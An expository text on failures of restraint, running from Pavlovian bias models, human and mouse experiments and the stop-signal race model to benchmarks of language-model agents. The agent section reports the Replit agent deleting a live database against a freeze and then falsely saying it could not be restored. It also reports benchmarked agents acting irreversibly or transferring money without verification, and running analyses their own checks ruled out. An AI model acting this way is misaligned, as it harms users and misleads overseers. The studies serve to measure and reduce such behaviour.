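Suppose the purchasing agent is waiting for a stock count when it sees a banner advertising a discount. Waiting for the count is worth 0.6 to it and ordering now is worth 0.3. The banner is worth 0.8 because discounts have led to good deals before. If the agent follows the go/no-go model with π at 0.5 and b at 0, the banner adds 0.4 to the value of ordering. This raises it to 0.7, above the value of waiting, so the agent orders. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, it would order 5% of the time without the banner and 73% of the time with it.

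The agent's values are correct throughout. Anyone who inspected Q alone would expect it to wait.

Raising the discount factor γ may not fix this. Suppose waiting leads to a reward of 0.8, discounted to 0.6. The table shows the effect of raising γ to 1, and of halving the weight of the cue instead.

| Case | Waiting | Ordering now, with the pull | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | Orders |
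| γ = 1, banner's value unchanged | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | Waits |
| γ = 1, banner's value rises too | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.53 = 0.83 | Orders |
| Original γ, weight halved | 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | Waits |

In the third case, the banner predicts a reward as far away as the one for waiting. The banner's value then also rises by a third, from 0.8 to 1.07, and its pull grows too. A more patient agent values the future reward more, but also responds more strongly to signs of it.

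Dayan and colleagues used a maze to show how the pull can look like short-sightedness. Their simulated agent was heading for food behind a fence when a light that it associated with food came on elsewhere. With a small ω, the agent usually reached the food first. As they increased ω, the agent went to the light first from more and more starting points, until it did so from almost anywhere. The discount factor γ stayed at 0.9, and the light and the food had the same nominal value.

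Dogs can make a similar mistake. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed food on the far side of a curved fence. Dogs ran around the fence if he released them far from the food, but if he released them close to it, they ran straight at it and got stuck. Dayan and colleagues argue that Pavlovian responses often look short-sighted because they are directed at whatever reward or cue is within reach. They don't claim that this explains all hyperbolic discounting, since people also discount that way in purely cognitive tasks with nothing to approach.

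### Cues for immediate and delayed rewards

Immediate rewards may be tempting partly because they exert a stronger pull than delayed ones. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024), in *Pavlovian impatience*, tested this online with 184 people. They first used a series of choices to find the immediate sum, about €13 on average, that each person liked as much as €28 in 120 days. Matching the two rewards this way was meant to ensure that any difference in behavior came from their timing, not their value.

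Participants then played a game with four gems. They had 600 milliseconds to collect a gem by pressing a key or leave it by doing nothing. The correct response was to press for two of the gems and not to press for the other two. In each pair, one gem offered the immediate reward and the other the delayed one. A colored edge showed which reward was available, but participants had to learn the correct response over 50 trials per gem, and the feedback was misleading 20% of the time. A wrong response was supposed to earn nothing.

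People pressed on an estimated 60% of trials with an immediate reward and 52% of trials with a delayed one. Separate analyses of trials where people should have pressed and trials where they should have held back showed a clear effect only in the second kind. The effect was also small, with a raw difference of 4 percentage points, compared with a median of 13 points in nine earlier studies that compared rewards with punishments.

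The researchers compared two explanations. In the cue-response model, seeing an immediate reward makes people more likely to press, as in the πV term above, with V fixed at 1 for immediate rewards and −1 for delayed ones. In the learning model, people learn faster when an immediate reward follows a press or a delayed reward follows restraint. The two models and a combination of them fitted the data almost equally well. But in simulations of the task, only the cue-response model reproduced people's behaviour, so the researchers tentatively preferred it.

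One weak point is how the rewards were matched. When people rated each reward on its own, they gave the immediate one 74 out of 100 on average and the delayed one 57, although they had treated the two as equal when choosing between them. The bias was stronger in people with a larger gap between their ratings. The cue may therefore have worked partly because people valued the immediate reward more, and not only because it was immediate.

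*Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with 389 people and replicated the main result. An immediate reward raised the odds of a press by about 46%, compared with about 40% in the first study, and this time the effect was clear both where people should have pressed and where they should have held back. The cue-response model was again the only one to pass all the researchers' checks. Many individuals showed no bias or the opposite bias.

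Two other findings from the first study did not recur. More impatient people had shown a stronger bias on trials that required restraint, but the larger study found no such link. The gap between ratings no longer predicted the bias either, which makes it less likely that a difference in value caused the whole effect.

The researchers had expected the bias to be stronger in people with more symptoms of several disorders that involve impatience. However, how much an immediate reward increased pressing was not related to alcohol or nicotine problems, depression, anxiety, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), disordered eating, impulsivity or body mass index. Choices between immediate and delayed money were not related to these measures either, so this sample may have been poorly suited to finding a link.

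The results for response speed were different. People made correct presses slightly faster for immediate rewards, which the first study had not found. This effect was stronger in people with more hyperactive and impulsive ADHD symptoms and in those who reported planning less. But people with more eating disorder symptoms or higher overall impulsivity tended to make mistaken presses faster for delayed rewards, the reverse of what the theory suggests. These links need replication because they were not predicted and the speed measure was not very reliable.

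### Mice that lick too soon

People in these tasks were still learning the rules, so some of their mistakes may have come from not yet knowing them. *Value Modulation of Self-Defeating Impulsivity*, by Liu, Reiner and colleagues, studied mice for waiting impulsivity, the failure to withhold an action during a delay. The mice were trained for two to three weeks before testing.

In each trial, a mouse smelled one of three odors, which signaled a large drop of water, a drop half that size or nothing. The mouse then had to wait about four seconds for a tone before licking. If it licked early, it got no water, and the next trial did not start any sooner.

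The 14 mice most often licked early when they expected the large drop, less often when they expected the small one, and rarely when they expected nothing. They also became more likely to lick as the tone approached.

The researchers' model explains both patterns. At each moment, the value of the coming water is its size R, multiplied by a discount D for the remaining delay and by the probability P that the mouse will hold out until the tone. If the rate of early licking is proportional to this value, with a constant c, then

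dP/dt = (cRDP) × P

Solving this from the start of the wait to the tone gives

(1 − P)/P = cR × (the sum of D over the wait)

The left side is the odds of licking early, with P now taken at the start of the wait. These odds should double when R doubles, whatever the mouse's discount rate or strength of bias. For example, a mouse that licks early on 40% of small-drop trials has odds of 0.67, so its odds for the large drop should be 1.33, which means licking early on 57% of those trials. Across the mice, the odds were on average 2.07 times as high for the large drop, close to the predicted factor of 2.

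This model is another reason to doubt that a higher γ would help. Over a four-second wait, the sum of D is 1.35 if γ is 0.5 per second and 3.26 if γ is 0.9. A mouse with the higher γ would have 2.4 times the odds of licking early, because the water would be worth more to it throughout the wait. If the mouse with the lower γ licked early on half its trials, the other would do so on 71%. The experiment did not vary discounting, so this prediction is untested.

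Liu and colleagues considered two other reasons why a mouse might lick early. Licking might relieve the mental effort of holding back, or the mouse might be testing whether the rule had changed. Neither should cause more early licking when the reward for waiting is larger. A mouse that weighs relief against water should give in less often when it would lose more water by doing so.

They also measured dopamine release in four mice to see whether the animals knew that licking early would lose them the water. No signal marked the mistake, but dopamine fell after early licks, as it does when an outcome is worse than expected. It fell further when the early lick came later in the wait, when the water was closer and worth more. The researchers conclude that the mice acted despite knowing the consequences. The evidence is good but not decisive, because they measured dopamine one to three seconds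 after the lick. For a lick in the last second of the wait, that period includes the time when the water was due, so some of the fall could reflect disappointment that it had not arrived.

In another experiment, researchers swapped which smell predicted water halfway through each session. Mice normally adjusted and began to lick early more often for the newly rewarded smell. In five mice, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release when the animals waited correctly on trials with the smell that no longer brought water. These mice kept licking early more often for that smell, while four control mice adjusted. This suggests that the urge to lick depends on the learned value of the cue, although the stimulation may have been stronger than any natural dopamine signal.

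### Ruling out steep discounting and slow learning

Steep discounting can produce early actions that look the same. The purchasing agent might order before the count comes back because it gives little weight to a surplus it will discover next month. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make sure that acting early doesn't bring any reward sooner. The pigeon task, the gem game and the mouse task all met this condition, at least when the feedback was accurate.

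The mice licked early more often when the drop was larger and as the tone approached. A very steep discounter might lick early by accident, because distant water would be worth so little that waiting and licking seemed almost equal, but it should make this mistake less often in both cases.

Slow learning is harder to rule out. Two people in Guitart-Masip and colleagues' study scored above 80% on three of the images but almost never held back for the image where holding back earned a reward. Someone who never holds back can't learn that doing so is rewarded. The pull toward acting may have started the habit, but not knowing about the reward could have kept it going, much as Prasad's agents never returned to the far reward.

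If slow learning caused the bias towards immediate rewards, the bias should shrink with practice. In both gem studies, accuracy rose over the session but the bias did not shrink. In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland reported that animals learned to drop an object down a chute for food, but later had trouble letting go of it. Slow learning cannot explain why a skill deteriorates after the animal has mastered it. Dayan and colleagues suggest that planning controls behavior early in training and habit takes over later, and that the Pavlovian pull interferes more with habits than with planning.

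A task with two buttons could also show whether a cue for an immediate reward simply energizes action or helps people learn. People should press more often in both cases, but they should choose the correct button more often only if the cue helps them learn. Burghoorn and colleagues did not use this design, which may be why their models were hard to tell apart.

The Pavlovian account doesn't fit every kind of waiting. In several studies of freely moving rodents, a larger reward led to fewer premature responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that those animals had to keep waiting, whereas their own mice had to hold back a tempting action. If so, an experimenter could vary the reward size to find out which kind of failure a task measures.

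### Building the bias into machines

Standard learning agents have no Pavlovian bias, but some engineers add one on purpose. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that searched for a hidden target in an area where satellite positioning sometimes failed. The agents learned which features of the radio environment predicted good or bad outcomes, and these predictions pushed them towards informative areas and away from hazardous ones. Compared with standard methods, the full system learned faster and spent less time where its position was uncertain. In simulations in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), an agent with Pavlovian learning also became competent far earlier than one without it, and adding planning gave the best results.

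The bias helped in these cases because the cues pointed the right way. Dayan and colleagues make the same point about animals, which learn faster when the response a cue triggers also brings the reward. If a cue pointed the wrong way, the same bias could draw a robot off its route, as the light did in the maze. A developer who expects this could lower the cue's weight, hide it until acting is safe, or have the agent precommit before the cue appears.

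If an agent stores action values, a developer can test for the problem directly by checking whether it acts more often than exploration explains when waiting has the higher stored value. Language model agents don't store such values. When one reports a failed check and proceeds anyway, its behavior may resemble the pigeon's, but nobody can tell from the report how much the model values stopping.

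## Whether language-model agents hold back when they should

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an app by describing it in plain English. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

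heise's *Artificial intelligence* gives more of the sequence, based on Lemkin's screenshots. A file of standing instructions required the agent to get permission before any change and to show the change first. The agent saw what looked like an empty database and ran a command that altered it without asking. It later wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrote that nobody could restore the data, which was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it.

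The agent's later statement that it "panicked" explains very little. It was answering Lemkin's questions, and what it told him about the backup at around the same time was false. But going ahead without asking Lemkin was rash by the standard applied earlier to deleting a folder, because the agent had clear instructions and asking would have taken a few minutes.

The software around the model made the mistake possible. Replit used a single database for testing and for live data. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but the product could not enforce a freeze. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, so it depended entirely on the model's restraint. Replit responded by separating the test and live databases and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

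One incident cannot show how often agents fail to hold back. It also cannot show whether an agent that held back in that case would be useful, since an agent that refused every database command would also have deleted nothing. Measuring restraint requires many cases where the agent should hold back and similar cases where it should go ahead.

### Laboratory tests in text form

The go/no-go task, an existing psychological test, includes both trials that call for a response and trials that call for holding back. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a text version to 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. On each trial, the model read the name of a color and had to answer PRESS for one color and WITHHOLD for the other. The researchers compared the results with those of 521 people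 who had done the ordinary version.

They also used the Stroop task. In the original, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the color of the ink. In the text version, a color label replaces the ink, and the model has to give the label and ignore the word.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-go trials answered with a press | 21% | 25% | 0% |
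| Stroop accuracy lost when word and color conflict | 5 points | 37 points | About 9 points |

The four-point difference on no-go trials is well within the margin of error. Much of the models' average error rate comes from nine of the 54 that could not do the task, meaning they did not reliably press more often for the go color than for the other one. The remaining 45 pressed wrongly on about 16% of no-go trials, which implies a rate of about 70% for those nine.

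The Stroop result is clearer. When the word and the color conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. On those trials, models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. For the nine larger models, the extra loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

A perfect score on the text version of the go/no-go task shows that a large model can apply a simple two-part rule, not that it has better inhibition than people. In the ordinary task, most trials call for a press and there is little time, so people get ready to press before they know which signal is coming. The text version has no time limit and no reaction time to measure. The model has the color in its input before it produces anything, and it "withholds" by writing a word, which is as much an action as writing PRESS. Nobody tested people on the text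 version, and many of their errors would probably disappear without the time pressure.

Earlier evidence had looked worse for the models. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models strings of letters and asked them to respond only to the one in the center. The models were almost always right when the neighboring letters called for the same response, but only 40% to 60% right when they called for the other one, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. People typically score 93% to 96% on conflicting strings like these. The researchers point out that the models may not have understood which letter was in the center. The models also did poorly on a card-sorting test in which the rule changed without warning, often keeping to the old rule.

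None of these tests closely resembles the situation of Replit's agent. In the laboratory tasks, the model learns from the instructions that some trials call for a different response, but an agent in the middle of a job has to notice for itself that it should not take the next step.

### Pairing a task to do with a task to decline

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where agents could send emails, edit files, make bookings and transfer money. The tasks in each pair differ only by one change to the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other by explicitly refusing or asking for clarification. For example, one task asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing on it. In the version where the agent should abstain,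 the year is 2024 in the file's own details but 2025 in the official register.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. One that always acts completes the first version at best and never declines the second, so it scores 0%. One that always refuses also scores 0%, for the opposite reason. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability

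p × (1 − p)

This is largest, at 25%, when p is one half. Each of these three agents could score 50% on a simple average over all the tasks, which a reader might take for moderate judgment.

The researchers ran 17 models once on each task. A program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action, and a language model judged whether its final answer was a refusal. In about half the pairs, the task was to produce a report, and the score depended only on the language model's judgment. The table shows three of the models and the average. The last column is the product of the two separate scores.

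| Model | Carried out the task it should do | Declined the task it should not | Both correct | Product of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 47.6% |

The best paired score was 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same score, but Gemini completed more tasks, while Claude declined more of the tasks it should decline.

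A model that can do a task is no more likely to notice when something is wrong with a near-copy of it. A model's paired score is about the product of its separate scores, as it would be if the two abilities were unrelated. Liu and colleagues also checked this pair by pair and found a correlation that averaged −0.10 across the models. This lack of a link is a reason not to expect restraint to improve automatically as models become more capable. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer versions completed more tasks but declined fewer of those they should have declined, while Claude and Gemini models became better at declining.

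Models spotted some problems much more easily than others, getting 67% of pairs right when a tool was missing but only 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. It made little difference whether the problem was visible at the start or came up during the work.

Models were also no more careful with tasks that involved an action, such as a payment or a deletion, than with tasks that only asked for information. They correctly declined 58.5% of the action tasks and 61.8% of the information tasks. An agent that considered the consequences of a mistake would be more willing to decline the action tasks, because a mistake there would change something.

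### Acting first and declining afterwards

One task asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. A real traveler would have lost the original seat without getting another. The researchers also checked what the agent had done, because a score based only on its final message would have counted this as a correct refusal.

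They call this post-hoc abstention, and it occurred in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it on about one in ten tasks that involved a state-changing action. In another 19.7% of runs, the agent neither held back nor refused. In 17.8%, it took no critical action but did not say it was declining, so the user might not know anything was wrong.

The flight case also has something in common with premature action. Cancelling would have been fine if a suitable seat had existed, so the agent's error was to cancel irreversibly before checking. Checking the rebooking conditions first would have left every option open.

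In other runs, the agent noted the problem and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money.

When the problem arose mid-task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. This is weaker evidence of poor restraint than it seems, because a model can have two conflicting dates in its input without comparing them. A better test would require the agent to work out for itself that it should stop, then check whether it does.

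### Correct diagnoses followed by forbidden analyses

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built such a test from industrial quality control and ran it on 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyze, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving factory processes. The method has strict prerequisites, such as showing that a gauge gives consistent readings before using them to judge a machine.

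The benchmark has 97 tasks. In each, the agent requests data, runs checks and decides at several points whether to continue, take a different route or stop. The agent is not told which prerequisite will fail. For 40 of the decision points, the researchers generated two versions of the data, so that the agent reaches the same point in the same project but the check passes in one version and fails in the other. They call it a go decision when the check passes and a no-go decision when it fails.

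Agents took the right route on 92% of the matched go decisions (margin of error 86% to 97%) and 19% of the no-go decisions (8% to 30%). No model got more than 25% of the no-go decisions right.

In one project, inspectors at an electronics factory accept or reject circuit boards by eye. Before the agent can use their reject counts, it has to show that the inspectors agree with an answer key. Kappa measures this agreement and is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The benchmark requires at least 0.60 from every inspector. In the no-go version, the lowest kappa was 0.46. The factory then rewrote its criteria, but a second study gave only 0.55. The agent should have stopped there and reported that nobody could yet judge the boards reliably by eye.

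All 13 models calculated both kappa values correctly and continued with the work. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria had not validated the inspections, but asked for more production data in the same step. It then ran four analyses of the reject counts, which it planned to label "non-certifying".

The same thing happened across the benchmark. On 272 no-go decisions, the agent reported a diagnosis that the scoring program confirmed, but it took the wrong route on 201. In 174 of those cases, the diagnosis came before the forbidden analysis in the agent's record of its work. That order does not prove that the model saw the diagnosis before choosing the analysis, because a single script can compute both. The circuit-board transcript is better evidence, because GPT-6 Astra stated, one step before running the analyses, that the check had failed.

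The agents also erred by going back when they should have moved on to the next stage. At two decision points, they had to confirm that an improvement had worked. In 23 of the 39 decisions where the confirmation succeeded, they went back and ran the analysis meant for a failed confirmation. When the confirmation had failed, they chose wrongly in only 1 of 26 decisions. Moving on too early and going back needlessly both seem to reflect a tendency to run one more analysis.

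### Pressure to finish, and unclear instructions

An agent might continue past a failed prerequisite because it treats an unfinished project as a failure. To test this, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that stopping at that point counts as a complete answer and that continuing earns nothing.

With this permission, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on the benchmark's 52 no-go decisions but fell from 82% to 67% on its 248 go decisions, which include those without a no-go partner. The model therefore got about 29 more no-go decisions right and nearly 40 more go decisions wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to use bad data than to abandon a sound project.

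Few of the other models changed as much. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on no-go decisions without losing accuracy on go decisions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve at all. Twelve of the 13 models stayed below 50%. Pressure to finish may therefore explain much of GPT-6 Astra's failure, but not most of the failures overall. Even for GPT-6 Astra the cause is uncertain, because the added paragraph also told the agent what to do when a check fails and how the scoring worked.

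The original instructions could be misread, partly because they specified no prerequisites or thresholds. In the circuit-board project, agents were also asked whether the reject share had held steady and how it compared with the target, and the forbidden analyses calculate exactly that. An agent that ran them and marked the results as provisional could reasonably claim to be answering the question.

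To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers ran another experiment with the models that had responded most and least to permission. Each model attempted 32 tasks three times under each set of instructions. One set stated the prerequisites and forbade any analysis that depended on a failed prerequisite. Another added reminders, in which the agent entered the values it had calculated and a program reported whether they met the prerequisites.

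| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra, no-go | GPT-6 Astra, go | DeepSeek V4 Pro, no-go | DeepSeek V4 Pro, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Permission in other words | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
| Rule stated | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Rule stated, with reminders | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

Stating the rule more than doubled DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on no-go decisions and barely reduced its accuracy on go decisions, so unclear instructions were part of its problem. It still got more than half of the no-go decisions wrong. The same rule halved GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on go decisions, and its gain on no-go decisions was within the margin of error. Reminders added little that the researchers could distinguish from chance. These results show that developers can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.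 However, the experiment tested only two models, chosen because they were extremes, so it can't show how a typical model would respond.

A smaller test in genetics more strongly supports the idea that instructions matter. Its instructions stated the prerequisites and what should follow if one failed. GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models made 62 of 72 no-go decisions and 288 of 306 go decisions correctly. When the researchers gave only the thresholds and left out the consequences, correct no-go decisions on first attempts fell from 20 of 24 to 17, and on one type of decision they fell from 4 of 6 to none. The genetics tasks also differed from the industrial ones in other ways, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

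Unclear instructions cannot explain the Replit case, where the order to change nothing was plain and repeated.

### Harmless calculations, and lack of skill

Under DMAIC-Bench's strict rule, a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent rejects the result in its report. In its report on the circuit boards, for example, GPT-6 Astra advised the managers not to certify the reject rate, and the extra calculations did no harm beyond wasting a little computing.

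Peng and colleagues therefore had certified quality-improvement experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the models, without knowing how the program had scored them. The sample included 32 no-go decisions that the program had marked wrong. In 17 of these, the report contained a conclusion or recommendation that the failed check ruled out. In the other 15, it omitted the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. After weighting the sample to represent all the no-go decisions that the 11 models reached, the researchers estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%.

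The gap between go and no-go decisions depends heavily on the scoring rule. In this sample, the gap was 73 percentage points under the program's rule, 45 when the researchers excused the calculations that the experts considered harmless, and 25 when they used the experts' own judgment of whether each decision was correct. About two-thirds of the 73-point gap therefore depends on treating a calculation as an action. The rest is harder to excuse, but some of it may reflect careless reporting in general, because the experts also found unsupported claims in 30% of the reports on go decisions.

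This objection applies less to AgentAbstain when a task involves changing something, because its program ignores look-ups and counts only critical actions, such as cancelling the flight. However, it also fails an agent that stops without saying anything. That is fair if the user needs to know what happened, but it doesn't show that the agent acted rashly.

Many of the errors in AgentAbstain were not due to a lack of skill. Even on pairs where a model had completed the task it should do, the median model failed to decline 41% of the partner tasks. Agents in DMAIC-Bench also did most of the work required of them, running between 92% and 100% of the required analyses on average.

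Lack of skill in diagnosis explains agents' wrong no-go decisions better than a failure to hold back does. Of the 548 such decisions recorded in DMAIC-Bench, only 201 followed a diagnosis that the program could confirm. In the other 347, the agent had usually calculated the wrong value, obtained one that supported the other route, or not done the calculation. Most of the errors may therefore be statistical mistakes.

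Agents made the right no-go decision only 26% of the time even when they had a confirmed diagnosis, compared with 14% when they did not. If faulty diagnosis were the main obstacle, removing it should have raised accuracy much more.

Nobody has measured how well people do on these tasks, and real engineers often ignore the same rules. In a private collection of 155 project reports, the researchers found 63 studies of gauges, of which only 16 applied one of the standard criteria. A low score on DMAIC-Bench shows that a model falls short of textbook standards, but not that it does worse than human engineers. Models may have learned to ignore the rules from human reports, though none of these studies of models traced the errors to training.

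### How far this resembles failed restraint

In DMAIC-Bench, 248 of the 300 decisions in a full set of tasks were go decisions, and agents usually failed on the other 52. In many cases, they had already recorded the reason to stop, much as people who press on the rare no-go signals know the rule. The action had not begun, so withholding it would have been action restraint in the sense used for the purchasing agent's $14,000 order.

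The causes may be quite different. An agent has no deadline that makes it prepare a response in advance, and it can write several paragraphs before it acts. Peng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on different versions of the same project, and the runs with forbidden analyses took about 12% longer than those that stopped correctly. The comparison covered only five projects and the data differed between runs, but it gives no sign that the agents rushed when they went wrong.

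GPT-6 Astra also responds to permission differently from a person who presses the button by mistake. The person already knows that pressing is wrong, so permission not to press should make little difference. A paragraph giving GPT-6 Astra permission not to act changed most of its no-go decisions, which suggests that it had misinterpreted its instructions. This explanation fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well, because more than half of its failures remained after the researchers stated the rule.

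These studies also lack the comparisons that would show whether agents fail to hold back for human-like reasons. None varied how attractive a reward cue was, so they provide no evidence for or against a Pavlovian bias in language models. They also didn't vary how many times an agent had acted before it had to decide whether to hold back. An experimenter could give the purchasing agent either ten or two hundred routine orders to approve before the $14,000 order. If the agent wrongly approved that order more often after the longer run, its restraint would be failing in something like the way a person's does. The experimenter would also have to repeat the limit just before the last order in some runs, because an agent may lose track of an instruction it read two hundred orders earlier.

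## The race model of stopping an action already under way

The purchasing agent was right to start sending its batch of forty orders, but it should have stopped when the manager wrote. Stopping an action already under way is called action cancellation, and the stop-signal task tests people's ability to do it. In the standard model of the task, each trial is a race between the action and the attempt to stop it.

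In the usual version of the stop-signal task, a person sees an arrow and presses the matching left or right key. On a minority of trials, a stop signal such as a tone or a change of color follows the arrow, and the person must cancel the press. The stop-signal delay (SSD) is the time between the arrow and the stop signal. People nearly always succeed in stopping when the delay is very short, and nearly always fail when the signal comes just before the finger moves.

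The go/no-go task has no such delay. One signal indicates whether to press, so someone who reads it before preparing a response has nothing to cancel. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (Verbruggen and Logan, 2015) notes that the two tasks also provide different measures. The go/no-go task mainly shows how often people press when they shouldn't, while the stop-signal task also lets researchers estimate how long stopping takes, called the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). They have to estimate it because a successful stop leaves no movement to time.

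### Two processes and a finishing line

The idea of a race predates the model. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, trace it to 1948, when Margaret Vince observed that people could not stop a response if the stop signal came more than 50 milliseconds (ms) after the cue to act. In 1966, Lappin and Eriksen found that people slowed their responses so that they could stop about equally often at different delays. Both results suggested that stopping depends on whether the process of stopping or the process of responding finishes first.

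*On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) turned this into a general theory. The arrow starts a going process, and the stop signal starts a separate stopping process. The person responds if the going process finishes first and withholds the response if the stopping process does. The stop signal can be external, such as a tone, or it can be the person's own discovery of an error.

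Let T_go be the time from the arrow to the press, and T_stop the time from the stop signal to the end of the stopping process. The probability of responding on a stop trial is then

P(respond) = P(T_go < SSD + T_stop)

The formula also applies to software. Suppose a program sends a payment ten seconds after starting work on it, and a stop command arrives at seven seconds but needs four more to take effect. The payment still goes out, because the stop would take effect only at eleven seconds.

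Suppose a person's going times follow a bell curve with an average of 470 ms and a standard deviation of 80 ms, and the stopping time is always the same. If the person fails to stop on half of the trials with an SSD of 250 ms, the stopping process must finish 470 ms after the arrow, the point that divides the going times in half. It started at 250 ms, so SSRT is 470 − 250, or 220 ms.

This one estimate predicts what share of responses will escape stopping at every other delay. At an SSD of 150 ms, the stopping process finishes at 370 ms, which is 1.25 standard deviations below the average going time. On a bell curve, about 11% of going times fall below that point, so about that share of responses should escape. At an SSD of 300 ms, the stopping process finishes at 520 ms, and about 73% should escape.

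The escape rate at a single delay isn't enough to measure how well someone stops, because it also depends on how fast they respond. If the person's stopping time rose from 220 ms to 270 ms, 73% of responses would escape at an SSD of 250 ms. The same percentage would escape if the stopping time stayed at 220 ms and the going times became 50 ms shorter.

In Logan and Cowan's full model, the stopping time also varies from trial to trial. If it still averages 220 ms but has a standard deviation of 60 ms, the difference between going and stopping times averages 250 ms, with a standard deviation of √(80² + 60²), or 100 ms. The model still predicts that half of the responses escape at an SSD of 250 ms, but the curve is flatter, with 16% escaping at 150 ms and 69% at 300 ms.

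These calculations assume that the person can cancel the press until the moment it happens. In reality, there is probably a point after which the person can no longer stop it, but Matzke and colleagues report that this final phase is very brief.

### What "independent" means

The model is usually called the independent race model because it makes two assumptions about how the processes relate. Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) state them formally in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*.

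Context independence means that going times have the same distribution whether or not a stop signal appears. For every time t and every SSD,

P(T_go ≤ t on a go trial) = P(T_go ≤ t on a stop trial)

On a stop trial, T_go is the time the going process would take if nothing cancelled it. Researchers never see the slow part of its distribution, because people manage to stop those responses. They therefore assume that T_go has the same distribution on stop trials as on ordinary go trials, and use the times from go trials instead.

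Stochastic independence means that, within a stop trial, a fast or slow going process reveals nothing about the speed of the stopping process. For all times s and t,

P(T_go ≤ s and T_stop ≤ t) = P(T_go ≤ s) × P(T_stop ≤ t)

A moment of drowsiness that slowed both processes would violate this assumption.

Both assumptions can hold even when the same factor affects going and stopping. For example, a drug could slow both by 50 ms on every trial without violating either assumption. Matzke and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which six people chose among two, four or six possible responses. In the best-fitting model, the going process slowed as the number of choices increased, but the stopping process did not. In other experiments, making the go task harder also affected stopping.

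The race model's assumptions generally hold in simple stopping tasks, but they can fail, particularly when the stop signal comes very early or people must decide whether a signal applies to them.

### Why escaped responses are fast

The race model predicts that responses that escape are faster on average than ordinary responses, and researchers can check this without knowing the stopping time. If the stopping time is fixed, every response that would finish before SSD + SSRT escapes, and every slower one is cancelled. Removing the slower responses lowers the average going time.

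For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average escaped response takes

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (SSD + SSRT − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the share of responses that escape stopping. The table applies the formula to the person whose going times average 470 ms.

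| SSD | Stopping process finishes | Responses that escape | Average time of escaped responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 370 ms | 11% | 332 ms |
| 200 ms | 420 ms | 27% | 371 ms |
| 250 ms | 470 ms | 50% | 406 ms |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 73% | 434 ms |
| 350 ms | 570 ms | 89% | 454 ms |

As the signal comes later, the escaped responses include more of the slow ones, and their average approaches 470 ms.

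The prediction also holds if the stopping time varies. The probability density of an escaped response at time t is

f_escaped(t) = f_go(t) × P(T_stop > t − SSD) / P(respond)

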